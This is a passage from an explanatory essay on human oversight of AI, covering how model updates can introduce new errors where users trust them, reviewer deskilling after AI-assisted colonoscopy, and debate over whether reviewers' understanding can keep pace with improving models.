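In the earlier comparison of two models on 1,000 questions, the old model got 960 right and the new one got 950 of those right, so compatibility is 950/960, or about 99%. It would be 100% if the update introduced no new errors. In the doctor's case it can't be lower than 930/950, or about 98%, even though the update is harmful. An update with a high score can therefore still do harm if its few new errors fall on cases that people have stopped checking. The paper also defines compatibility with one user's mental model, which requires the new version to make no new errors on the cases where that user trusts the AI.

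To test the effect on people, the researchers had online workers use an AI's advice to judge whether boxes were defective. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could instead get the right answer another way, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which boxes the AI got wrong, such as all the blue squares.

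After 75 of the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. People earned more when it now failed only on small blue squares. When its errors moved to boxes where they had learned to trust it, they earned less than people whose AI had not improved, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict reoffending, loan defaults and hospital deaths, first on 200 real examples and then on 5,000. The larger training sets improved the predictions overall, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. These figures probably exaggerate the problem for current AI systems, since a classifier trained on 200 examples gets many cases right by luck that a later version may well get wrong. Penalising new errors during training made updates more compatible, at first with little loss of accuracy. A company that buys its AI from a developer can't do this itself,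 but it can compare the two versions before switching.

Written lists of limits go out of date in the same way. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover. People could solve all of them, while the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September on the version of the test meant for comparing models. A training course that taught staff in spring that AI can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game would have been badly out of date by autumn. Progress on one test doesn't show that the same weakness has gone from ordinary work, so staff need to recheck the limits that matter to them. Rechecking is easier if each entry on the list includes the model, the date and an example anyone can rerun.

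### Losing the skill to check

People also need to stay skilled enough to notice when AI is wrong. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a drop that chance alone would rarely produce.

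The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they were not beginners who had failed to learn. But the researchers compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI or not, and other things changed between the periods. Critics pointed out that the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more tired or hurried, and the patients may have differed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, slightly less often than they had without AI in the first. That difference could be due to chance, but it would also fit a change in workload or patients.

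The results also don't show whether doctors lost skill or paid less attention. A doctor used to on-screen warnings may look less carefully on days without them, and recover after a few weeks of working alone. Airline pilots keep up their skills by flying by hand, and Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people who supervise AI do the task regularly without it. They also warn that people who learn a task with AI from the start may never gain the skill to check the AI's work.

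### Will understanding catch up?

Some people expect these problems to shrink with practice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They expect a growing share of human work to be controlling AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues, who disagree, describe two related arguments, that people will learn when to trust AI agents as they did with search engines, and that better explanations and records will give reviewers what they need. The programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did catch more defects after they saw their results. If errors become rarer, less harm will also get past even an inattentive reviewer.

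Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent through many steps, and that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* also implies that the better a system gets, the less practiced its operators are when it fails.

Reviewers also learn more slowly when errors are rarer. Suppose the reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 8 serious errors in 1,000 reports when prevalence is 2%, checks 1,000 reports a month. The reviewer would see 25 errors in about three months. If prevalence fell to 0.2%, that would take about 31 months, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model several times.

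Sharing reports could make up for much of the lost experience. If thirty such offices pooled theirs, they would collect 24 errors a month, enough to look for a pattern while the model is still in use. This would work only if the offices used the same model for similar tasks and staff were willing to report what they caught. Sharing would not reveal errors that all thirty offices miss, including those that training has made hard for people to notice.

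Bowkis and colleagues object more fundamentally that some AI work may rest on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all. More experience wouldn't help a reviewer who can't tell whether an argument is right. They accept that most fields correct mistakes of judgement over time. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But Bowkis and colleagues think this process works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are hard to test, and that safety research on very capable AI can't wait for it. Their argument is strongest for such safety research. A business forecast may also be hard to judge at first, but its readers can eventually compare it with the results.

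Both sides may be partly right. If the share of reports that are bad falls from 2% to 0.2%, while reviewers go from catching 40% of them to catching none, the number that get through still drops from 12 per 1,000 reports to 2. Reviewers would then understand the system less, but their organisation would be better off unless the remaining errors were much more serious.

A study could separate the two predictions by following the same reviewers through several model updates. After each update, the researchers would plant errors like those other people had found in the new version. Reviewers' detection rates should dip after each update, then recover before the next one if understanding is catching up, but not if models are changing too fast. Researchers could also test whether some work is beyond reviewers altogether. Following an idea from Bowkis and colleagues, they could give non-specialists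 the best available tools and ask them to judge specialist work whose correct answers experts already know. If the non-specialists approved wrong answers just as often after months of practice, time alone would be unlikely to solve the problem.
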